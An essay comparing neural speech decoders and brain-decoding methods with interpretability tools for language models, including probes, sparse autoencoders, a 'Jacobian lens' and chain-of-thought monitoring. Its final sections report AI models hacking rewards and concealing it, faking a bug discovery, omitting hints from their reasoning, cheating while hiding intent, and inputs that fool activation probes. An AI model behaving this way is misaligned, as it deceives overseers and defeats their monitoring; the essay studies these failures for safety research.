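Chirimuuta argues that the trade-off between prediction and understanding in this field will last. The cells compute something complicated, so a model that predicts their responses accurately must be complicated too. Even if somebody wrote down the network's equation, it would have so many terms that a neuroscientist could not see what changing one of them would do. She also thinks that such a network does not help neuroscientists answer the important question of why cells compute one function and not another. They may find, for instance, that a function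 computed by cells in the eye is an efficient way to transmit images, but they cannot ask why cells compute a function that they have not been able to extract from the weights.

Cynthia Rudin's finding that simple models often match opaque ones does not refute this, because no simple model has predicted these cells as well as the networks have. A better objection is that scientists can learn from an accurate network without understanding all of it. In 2019, Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues took a network trained to predict retinal cells and looked for the few internal units that mattered for particular effects. For example, some retinal cells respond when a regular series of flashes stops. The researchers reduced the network to a small circuit that reproduced this response, and used it to propose a new explanation that experimenters can test on real retinas.

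Chirimuuta could reply that the small circuit accounts for responses to a few artificial stimuli and would predict responses to natural scenes badly, so no single model is both accurate and intelligible. That seems right. But she also concludes that better prediction will not bring better understanding of the brain. This does not follow, because scientists can use one model to build another. They can run thousands of experiments on the network in a day, look for a simpler pattern in the results and then check that pattern in an animal. The older models were also easier to understand partly because they left out what the cells do outside the laboratory. A neuroscientist who knows only those models can predict how the cells would respond if a bar of light grew brighter, but will often be wrong about how they respond to a photograph.

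### Speech from the motor cortex

When Chirimuuta wrote in 2020, recurrent networks had not yet proved useful to patients in everyday life. They have since become part of the most successful speech decoders. A participant sees a sentence and tries to say it while electrodes record from the brain areas that control the mouth and throat. A network learns from many such attempts to estimate which speech sound the person is trying to make, and it updates its estimate several times a second. A language model then finds a likely sequence of words that fits the sounds.

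Researchers usually report the word error rate, which *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) defines as (S + D + I)/N. S, D and I are the numbers of words the decoder substitutes, deletes and inserts, and N is the number of words in the intended sentence. If someone tries to say "please bring my glasses now" and the screen shows "please bring my classes", the decoder has substituted one word and deleted another, so the error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

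In 2023, a participant with ALS known as T12 reached 62 words per minute. The decoder's error rate was 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with 125,000 words, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants. Harrell, known as T15, has 256 electrodes. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that his decoder's error rate with 125,000 words was 9.8% at first and later fell to 2.5% when he copied sentences and 3.7% in conversations where the researchers had a record of what he meant.

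Harrell has also used the system at home without researchers present. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that over 19 months he spoke more than 183,000 sentences in over 3,800 hours of use and kept a full-time job. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), puts his accuracy at 99.2% of words when copying sentences, at 56 words per minute. This is a much better record than a short laboratory test could provide, but it comes from one man.

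Other systems produce a voice directly. One speaks for a woman who lost her speech after a stroke, at 47.5 words per minute, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and a delay of about a second. But according to the same 2026 review, her general test sentences had appeared in the training data about seven times each on average, so the test does not show how well the system handles new sentences. Another system gives Harrell a synthetic voice with a delay of less than 10 milliseconds. It follows the speed and melody he intends and does not turn his coughs into speech, according to *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*. However, it has no language model to correct its output, and listeners understood only about 60% of the words.

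The language model contributes much to the text decoders as well. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) describes a network that turned Harrell's recordings into letters without any language model and got 23.8% of the characters wrong. The decoder he uses, which has a language model, gets 2.5% of words wrong, but its network is also different, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the language model. Still, a fluent sentence on the screen is not evidence that every word of it was recoverable from his brain activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, likewise warn that if a program that reconstructs pictures from brain activity can only produce natural-looking ones, some of the detail comes from the program.

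Companies have begun testing their own implants. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease had used its fully implanted device to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. This is the company's own account of its first participant.

### Speech that nobody tries to say aloud

All these people were trying to speak, even if no intelligible sound came out. Inner speech, which a person only imagines, is harder to decode. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in *Cell* on four participants with electrodes in the motor cortex. Inner speech produced patterns there similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. For the participants who tested real-time decoding, the error rate was between 14% and 33% with a 50-word vocabulary and between 26% and 54% with 125,000 words. The decoder could also sometimes pick up numbers that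 participants were silently counting, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers to themselves. The researchers therefore tested a safeguard that keeps the decoder off until the user thinks of an unusual password.

Results without implants are much poorer. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields it produces. In *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, Csaky (2023) used both methods to collect many recordings of inner speech from a few people, and reports that attempts to decode them mostly failed.

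Apparent successes can also be misleading. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) points out that the brain recordings for neighbouring words overlap when people process continuous speech. A decoder that receives several words together can use this overlap as a clue without recognising the words from the brain's response. A decoder that relies on the timing of speech the patient heard would be no use to a patient who cannot speak. To remove the clue, the researchers assembled 200 test sentences from brain recordings of single words made at different moments, using a vocabulary of 92 words.

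The engineers who built the speech decoders did not know how a thought becomes a sentence, but they knew from neurologists which brain areas move the mouth and from linguists which sounds make up English words. They also knew what the participants were trying to say during training, because they had chosen the sentences. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) lists 12,100 such sentences for T12 and 10,948 for Harrell. The decoders therefore show that people can read a brain without fully understanding it, but not that they can do so knowing nothing about it.

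### What a successful decoder shows

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that a part of the brain does not necessarily represent information just because a decoder can extract it. They call the inference from decoding to representation the decoder's dictum. In their sense, activity represents something only if it carries the information and the rest of the brain uses it. A neighbour might work out from a house's electricity meter when the family is cooking, but the family doesn't use the meter to decide when to eat.

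Their main examples come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. In the primary visual cortex, cells that respond to lines at the same angle sit together in columns. A program can use fMRI data to identify the angle of the lines a person is looking at, even though the voxels are too coarse to show the columns. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Each voxel may contain slightly more columns for one angle than another, or the program may be using a larger-scale bias in the brain's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the picture. If either of the last two explanations is right, the program does not use the columns, though the brain presumably does.

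Decoding can also point to the wrong area. In one experiment, a program identified the direction of motion correctly 86% of the time from the primary visual cortex but only 65% of the time from V5, even though most cells in V5 respond to a particular direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. And a failure to decode does not show that the information is missing. Researchers can tell which face a monkey is looking at from recordings of single cells, but a program could not tell from fMRI of the same areas.

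Researchers also cannot tell which voxels carry information by looking at which ones a decoder relies on. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a decoder may give a large weight to a voxel that carries none. Suppose the activity in voxel A is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, plus random noise, and voxel B contains only the same noise. If the noise is 3, A is 4 for a cat and 2 for a dog, while B is 3 for both. Subtracting B from A removes the noise and leaves 1 for a cat or −1 for a dog. A map of the weights would therefore make B look as important as A, although B carries no information about the animal.

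In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf distinguishes two goals neuroscientists may have. Some want a reliable sign of a mental process, much as doctors use a blood marker to detect a disease. Others want to find the brain activity that carries the process out. One research group trained a program that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93% sensitivity and specificity. The program could be very useful for detecting pain in people who cannot report it, even if some of the activity it uses only accompanies pain. Weiskopf also reports a trade-off within decoding. In one study, as researchers adjusted a decoder to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 72%, the correlation between the weight maps from repeated training fell from 0.5 to zero, so the most accurate decoder was the least informative about where in the brain to look.

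### Binary patterns and decimal digits

Encoding models seem to avoid this problem, because researchers can build them from features that the brain might use. In 2016, Leonardo Fernandino and colleagues rated words for their connection with colour, motion, sound, shape and action. They used these ratings to predict brain activity for words that were not used to build the model, with 61% accuracy where chance would give 50%. They suggested that the brain represents concepts as combinations of sensory and motor features.

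A simulation with numbers shows why this conclusion is unreliable. Researchers wrote each number from 0 to 99,999 as a string of 17 binary digits and treated the digits as the activity of 17 voxels. They then fitted a linear model to predict each binary digit from the number's five decimal digits, training it on 90% of the numbers and testing it on the remaining 10,000. On average, the predicted pattern was closer to the correct binary string than to about 70% of the strings in the test set, compared with 50% by chance. The word study's reasoning would wrongly imply that the binary strings encode decimal digits.

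The model works because decimal and binary notation describe the same numbers in related ways. The first of the 17 binary digits is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so it is 1 if the first decimal digit is 7, 8 or 9, and 0 if that digit is 5 or less. The model can use this regularity even though binary notation uses only 0 and 1. Similarly, the brain might represent words in a format unrelated to colour or sound, and ratings for colour and sound could still predict its activity as long as similar words tend to get similar ratings.

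Even a perfect prediction of a brain response would leave it unclear which features the brain uses. Suppose a voxel's response to a rectangle of height h and width w is 3h + w. This equals 2(h + w) + (h − w), so a researcher who describes rectangles by height and width and one who describes them by the sum and difference of the two will both predict the response perfectly. If either concluded from this that the brain uses her features and not the other's, she would be making a mistake that Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the feature fallacy.

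### How decoding limits the possible theories

Kriegeskorte and Douglas nevertheless think that neuroscientists learn something from a successful decoder. It shows that the brain activity contains the information in a form the decoder can use, which is harder to reconcile with some theories than with others. If a weighted sum of cells' activity is enough to recover the information, a single cell further along could also recover it, since cells roughly add up weighted inputs. But Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept that this constrains theories only weakly, because decoding reveals the results of the brain's computation and not how the brain reaches them.

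Researchers can strengthen the evidence by making the test harder. A decoder that separates one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog would work even on signals from the retina, where any two pictures produce different activity. If a decoder trained on signals from a brain region also works on new pictures of cats and dogs, the region probably contains something more general. Researchers could then use artificial pictures that show only a cat's or a dog's ears. If the decoder still works, the region probably responds to ears.

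Researchers can also compare brain activity with what people do. Mark Williams and colleagues decoded the category of a shape from two visual areas while people tried to identify it. Decoding from an early area worked equally well whether or not the person answered correctly. Decoding from a later area, the lateral occipital complex, worked only on trials where the person was right, which suggests that people's answers depend on that area. Ritchie and colleagues think even this is not enough, because activity can correlate with behaviour without the brain using it. They prefer tests in which a psychological model links activity to behaviour in detail. For example, people take longer to classify an object when its pattern of activity lies close to the boundary between two categories, as a standard model of decision-making predicts.

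The speech implants have provided one such constraint. Textbooks have long described Broca's area, at the front of the brain, as central to producing speech. T12's surgeons placed electrodes in part of it and in the neighbouring motor cortex. Francis Willett and colleagues could decode speech well from the motor cortex but found almost no information about mouth movements, sounds or words in the part of Broca's area they recorded from. By Ritchie and colleagues' own argument, this does not prove that the area has no role, and the electrodes covered only a few millimetres in one person. Still, anyone who thinks this part of the brain controls speech movements now has to explain why the recordings from it contained so little information about them.

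### Deep brain stimulation

Doctors also change the brain's activity without agreeing on why it helps. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes deep in the brain, and a device in the chest sends them roughly 130 electrical pulses a second. Alim-Louis Benabid's team in Grenoble began using it against tremor in 1987. Well over 100,000 people have received it since, mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Randomised trials have confirmed that it helps many patients whose medicines no longer work well.

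Stimulating some brain areas has much the same effect as destroying them, so doctors first thought that the electrical pulses silenced the cells there. Later recordings showed that the pulses also excite the fibres leading away from those cells. Many researchers now think that the treatment works mainly by disrupting an abnormally strong rhythm in the circuits that control movement. These explanations may all be partly right, and different ones may apply to different diseases. In 2025, American regulators approved a stimulator that measures this rhythm in people with Parkinson's disease and adjusts the current in response. The device can work whether or not the rhythm causes the symptoms, as long as the rhythm reliably indicates when the patient needs more stimulation.

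The same technique has been less successful against depression. In one trial, surgeons implanted electrodes in 90 patients, and doctors switched the current on for only some of them during the first six months. By then, 20% of the patients with stimulation and 17% of those without had improved substantially, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tremor often stops within seconds, so a doctor can try one setting after another and watch the patient's hand. Depression lifts over weeks or months, if at all, so a doctor treating it cannot search this way and would benefit far more from knowing which circuit to stimulate and why.

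### Copying a brain

The second sense of reading a brain leads to a more ambitious idea, whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a computer model that behaves like the original. In a 2008 report, the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this would not require understanding the whole brain. Scientists would need to know how each kind of part responds to its inputs and how the parts connect, and a computer would then calculate how the whole brain behaves. The enthusiasts who simulated the 6502 microprocessor from photographs used this approach on a chip, and their simulation ran its games.

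Transistors are simple, however, and engineers already knew how they behave. Nobody knows how much detail about a brain cell an emulation would need. A wiring map shows which cells connect and at how many points, called synapses. It does not directly show how strong each synapse is, how readily each cell fires, or how chemicals that drift between cells alter both. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Forty years later, no generally accepted simulation reproduces everything the worm does.

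In 2024, an international team published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, followed in 2025. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female's wiring into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total reaches a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses, and used predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger to decide whether it excited or inhibited others. When they activated its sugar-tasting neurons, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and make the fly extend its mouthparts. About nine in ten of the predictions they checked agreed with experiments on real flies.

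This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's premise more strongly than one might expect, since the model's neurons are very crude. But the tests concerned feeding and grooming, in which a fairly short chain of neurons leads from sensation to movement. The simulated brain is inactive until stimulated, and it cannot learn. A hungry fly responds to sugar differently from one that has just eaten, but the wiring map does not show how hungry the fly was.

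Janne Lappalainen and colleagues found another way to fill in what the map lacks. They built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits, left the properties of its neurons unspecified, and set them by training the network to detect motion in videos. Its predictions of how individual types of neuron respond to light and movement agreed with 26 earlier studies. But to choose the training task, the researchers had to know what the circuits were for. Emulation is supposed to work without such knowledge of the whole, and for most of the brain nobody has it in such a precise form.

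The largest project in mice so far is MICrONS, which published its main results in 2025. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, and then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of tissue. This tissue, roughly a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain, contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers also trained a neural network on recordings from several mice. It predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of images that it had not been trained on, such as moving dots. It could also help to predict a neuron's anatomical type.

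This network, which the project's researchers call a digital twin, is a very good encoding model, not an emulation. It learned from the neurons' activity and not their wiring, so its internal parts need not correspond to any cells in the mouse, and Chirimuuta's argument applies to it. Scientists can test images on it much faster than on a mouse. They have used it to predict which image a neuron responds to most strongly, then confirmed the prediction in the mouse.

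A full emulation would match the brain part by part, so it would be just as complicated. Scientists could stop it, rerun it from the same state and remove any cell without harming an animal. Jonas and Kording could do the same with their simulated chip, but the standard analyses still did not show how it worked.

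## Reading an artificial network before understanding it

Casey Harrell speaks through a decoder although neuroscientists cannot explain how his brain produces a sentence. Some researchers hope that people can similarly read artificial networks, and perhaps supervise them, before understanding them. They argue that people can read useful content from a brain without a theory of the brain, and that artificial networks resemble brains in the relevant way. Conan (2025) makes the comparison in passing in a master's thesis, *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, writing that researchers use the activations of artificial neurons "in the same way as we observe a human brain".

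The premise about brains holds for some kinds of reading but not others. Speech decoders recover the words that a cooperative person is trying to say. Supervising an artificial network is more like lie detection, which is much less dependable. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues scanned the brains of people who denied recognising their own date of birth, and detected the deception in every case. But when participants secretly moved a finger or toe on seeing certain other dates, accuracy fell to 33%.

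An artificial network does not have to work like a brain for researchers to read it. Brain cells exchange signals in loops, while most language models pass numbers through a fixed series of layers, but reading a network requires only two conditions. Its activations must contain the information in a form that people can extract, and that information must affect what the network does. Researchers can test both conditions directly.

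### How a probe works

A probe does for an artificial network roughly what a decoder does for a brain. Researchers choose a property and run the network on inputs for which they already know it. They record the network's activations, train a small model to predict the property from those activations, and test the model on held-out inputs.

The simplest probe calculates p = softmax(Wx), where x is the list of activations and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. Multiplying W by x gives each answer a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose a probe classifies a square on a board as empty, black or white, and the scores are 3, 1 and 0. The powers are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

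This probe is linear because it computes its scores only by weighting and adding its inputs. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It can recover information stored in a more complicated form, but it can also compute more of the answer itself. A powerful enough probe could work out the board from a list of moves alone, in which case researchers would learn nothing about the network from the probe's success.

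### Recovering an Othello board

In Othello, a player places a disc on an 8 × 8 board to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Anyone who has only a list of moves must therefore work out which discs have changed colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue such lists with legal moves. It received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and its training data contained no boards, colours or rules.

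After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised the games. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it, a network trained on the rest still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time.

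The researchers then trained probes to recover the contents of each square on the board. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but the best nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network with random weights, the same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong about 26% of the time. This control is important because random weights still pass on some information about the moves, which a probe can learn to use. Without it, a researcher might have taken the improvement from 47% to 26% as a sign that the network represented the board.

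Even when a probe is accurate, that does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. If a layer passes on the numbers 7 and 4 for a later layer to add, a probe can recover their difference, even though the network never calculates it. The decoder's dictum in neuroscience has the same problem.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its internal board by changing it. If the probe found a white disc on square E6, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe found a black one, then let the network continue. They had to repeat the change in several layers because later layers partly restored the original board. If the network was using the board, its predicted moves should have been legal on the altered board.

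After the change to the network's internal board, its predictions mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 cases, they contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions measured against the same altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for these boards by memorizing similar positions, so this is strong evidence that it calculates its moves from an internal board.

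The linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled the discs black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) finds that linear probes work well when the labels are "mine" and "yours". A white disc is "mine" on White's turn and "yours" on Black's, so a linear probe for white discs would need different weights on alternate turns. As in brain imaging, a failure to decode something may mean only that the researcher looked for it in the wrong form.

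This problem could be common. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that trained networks often represent a subject in terms that do not match its natural variables, and that their competence is made up of many fragments that are each reliable locally. Researchers could guess the right labels for Othello because the game offers few alternatives, but they have no short list of what a network might represent about a storm or a disease.

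The Othello result does not depend on one particular network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board from seven language models with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needed no labelled boards. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained on Othello on new tasks and found that they treated different boards alike when the same moves were legal. Both findings can be true, because a network can use its internal board to choose a legal move and still fail to use it for other tasks.

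### Finding concepts without labels

A probe detects only what researchers have thought to look for. They could instead check what activates each artificial neuron, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and store each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these patterns. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then uses them to build an approximation of x, called x̂. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λΣf, where Σf is the sum of the features and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. This favours accurate approximations that use few features.

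Suppose two neurons represent three concepts: "cat" as (1, 0), "law" as (0, 1) and "music" as (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly as either 3 units of "cat" plus 4 of "law", or 5 units of "music". Training favours "music" because the features add up to 5 instead of 7. This is usually right if most texts involve few concepts. But a text about a legal dispute over a cat could produce the same activations, and the autoencoder would still rebuild them as "music".

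Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affected the model's answers, at least when set far above its normal range.

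Sparse autoencoders also have known failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists features that are never active, duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from different starting weights. One feature can also absorb part of another. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may stay inactive for "short" because a feature specific to that word is active instead. Someone who used the general feature as a detector would miss such cases without any warning.

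In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers compared how well sparse autoencoders and ordinary linear probes detect harmful requests. The linear probes worked better on kinds of request that were not in the training data, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders may still be more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label, but the comparison did not test this.

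Probes and autoencoders are themselves trained models, so some of what researchers find may come from the tool. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes going back to single neurons and treating each reading as a measurement. Researchers would have to state which inputs they averaged over, the unit, and the evidence that the result comes from the network. When comparing stages of training, they would also have to state the smallest change they could detect.

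Wilam, for instance, looks for neurons that respond to a Python "for" loop by comparing prompts where "for" begins a loop with prompts where it appears in a comment or a name. For each neuron, he subtracts the average response to the second group from the average response to the first, then divides the difference by the neuron's normal variation. He repeats this with newly drawn prompts to see how much the result changes, and compares the result with one from a network with random weights. This makes a reading easier to repeat, but it shows only which neurons respond to a concept. Researchers would still have to alter or remove those neurons to find out what they do.

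### Putting activations into words

Newer methods turn activations directly into words. The Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced one called the Jacobian lens. It identifies the words that a set of activations would, on average, make a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

Suppose that raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score for the word "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The average effect is 2 per unit. For each layer, the researchers averaged effects of this kind over 1,000 texts and collected them in a table J, the average of ∂h_final/∂h, where h is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The readout is softmax(W_U norm(Jh)), where norm rescales the numbers and W_U is the table the model uses to turn its last activations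 into scores for words. Averaging over many texts separates an activation's general tendency to make the model produce a word from its effect in one particular sentence.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 such questions. Like the altered Othello boards, these swaps show that the model was using the information the researchers had read.

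The lens has also detected things a model's developers would want to know. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout even for unrelated questions, but never for a similar model without this training. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the readout before anything in the model's text suggested deception.

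Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns found by the lens to the "global workspace", which one theory of consciousness describes as a small part of the brain's activity that many other processes can use. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, but many parts of the network use them. The model and the brain also differ in large ways. For example, the model can access its earlier activations without loss, whereas human working memory fades within seconds.

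Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop this theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that their commentary grew out of several exchanges with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. They gave it expert scrutiny but did not test it independently. For reading a model, the difference in outputs may matter more than any similarity to the brain. Much of what a brain controls has nothing to do with words, but a language model can act only by producing text, so it may be convenient for the network to store its intermediate results in a form close to words.

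The lens can show only single items from the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction planted in a text) appears as two separate words. It also does not show how words are related. A readout containing "user", "assistant" and "deceive" would not show who was deceiving whom. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and some readouts from later layers make no sense to the researchers.

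Other methods produce whole sentences. Researchers can insert activations into a prompt that asks a language model to describe them, or train a model to answer questions about them. They can also train one network to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Sentences can express relations that a list of words cannot, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that these methods need more computation and may produce descriptions with no basis in the activations. The fluent sentences on Harrell's screen raise a similar doubt, because a language model supplies some of what the recordings lack. Rebuilding the activations is a partial check on the description, though two networks trained together could develop a code in which words do not mean what a human reader thinks they mean.

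### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Someone using the lens can also easily misjudge what a model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

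Across eight passages, the name of the language was about as readable during the continuation as during the questions. The pattern that showed up as "Spanish" in the readout did not keep the model writing in Spanish, although anyone who saw it could reasonably have thought it did. The model must have used information about the language in some other form.

The lens sometimes fails to show information that the model is using. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, and changing those numbers changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

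These results are a problem for anyone who wants to supervise a model by reading it. If the lens shows a word such as "fake", that is a reason to investigate, but the absence of such words is poor evidence that the model is honest. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour reinforced often enough in training might become automatic and bypass the patterns that the lens can read.

### Reading without a cooperative speaker

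Researchers who study artificial networks have a large advantage over neuroscientists. They can record every activation, change any of them and rerun the network from the same state. They can also compare the network with an untrained copy. Harrell's 256 electrodes record a tiny sample of his brain's cells, and nobody can replay one of his sentences with a single cell's activity changed.

Complete access did not help Jonas and Kording understand their simulated chip. The Othello researchers succeeded with similar access partly because they had a program that could calculate the correct board for every game and a specific hypothesis that the network kept track of the board. They needed the correct answers to train the probe and to judge whether the network responded properly to a change.

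Researchers can check a speech decoder's output by asking the participant what he meant. A language model can also answer questions about itself, but its answers may not describe what happened inside it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

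Gurnee and colleagues found that some self-reports depend on the model's internal state. They told a model that somebody might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they had inserted the pattern for a word such as "lightning", the model named the right word in most trials. But when they inserted nothing and wrote the start of its answer, claiming it had detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". A researcher who did not know whether a word had been planted could easily have believed this answer.

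Researchers can test a detection method by training a model to have a hidden goal and checking whether the method finds it. In 2024, an Anthropic team tested simple linear probes on models trained to misbehave after a certain signal. The probes almost perfectly distinguished cases in which the models were about to misbehave from cases in which they were not. However, a goal that researchers deliberately add may be easier to detect than one that develops during ordinary training, in which case the probes would do worse on the goals that matter most.

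A supervisor must also consider deliberate concealment, like the finger movements in Ganis's experiment. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that made a language model carry out harmful requests while its activations looked harmless to a probe. In some tests, the share of harmful requests that the probe caught fell from 100% to zero. The researchers had access to the model's internals, which most users of a commercial model lack. But developers could create a similar problem themselves if they penalise a model whenever a probe finds signs of deception. The training may remove the deception, or it may only change the activations so that the probe no longer detects it.

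### Written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this text without a probe, and developers use other models to search it for signs of misbehaviour. The text is often useful because a network can do only a limited amount of work before producing each word, so it has to write down some results of a long calculation to use them later. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this. When they suppressed the patterns that the lens reads, the model's performance on school mathematics problems suffered much less if it could write out the steps.

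But the written steps are also an output of the network, and training usually rewards them for leading to a good answer, not for describing how the network reached it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written steps mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Developers can also make the text less informative by trying to improve it. In another experiment from 2025, OpenAI penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that year calling written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

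When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. By the company's definition, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI tested monitorability both under ordinary conditions and under conditions that gave the model a reason to evade monitoring.

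When Astra misbehaves, its text reveals less about it than earlier models' text did, but the finding does not mean that Astra misbehaves more often. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the problem, which makes its report more credible. The decline is especially worrying because, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

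Forkast links the less legible text to "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a network repeat some of its internal processing. This is plausible because the network can keep results in its activations without writing them out, but Forkast is a secondary source and reports no test that isolates the cause. Whatever the cause, developers had relied on a property of earlier models that they did not fully understand, and they could not preserve it in the next model.

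### Complete understanding or useful readings

Researchers disagree about how to respond to such failures. Barez and colleagues describe six approaches to interpretability. Supporters of "ambitious" interpretability want a complete account of the mechanisms inside a network, while supporters of "pragmatic" interpretability want readings and interventions that work on a task that stands in for a real safety problem.

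The case for the ambitious approach is that a useful reading can fail without warning. Someone who knew every mechanism in a network could say which ones a probe misses and what would happen under new conditions. Some researchers try to make the mechanisms easier to understand by changing the network. In 2025, OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the weights were zero. The researchers could then trace, for example, the few parts that choose the right kind of closing quotation mark in a line of code. But such models need far more computing power to train than ordinary models of similar ability, and choosing a quotation mark is much simpler than making a plan.

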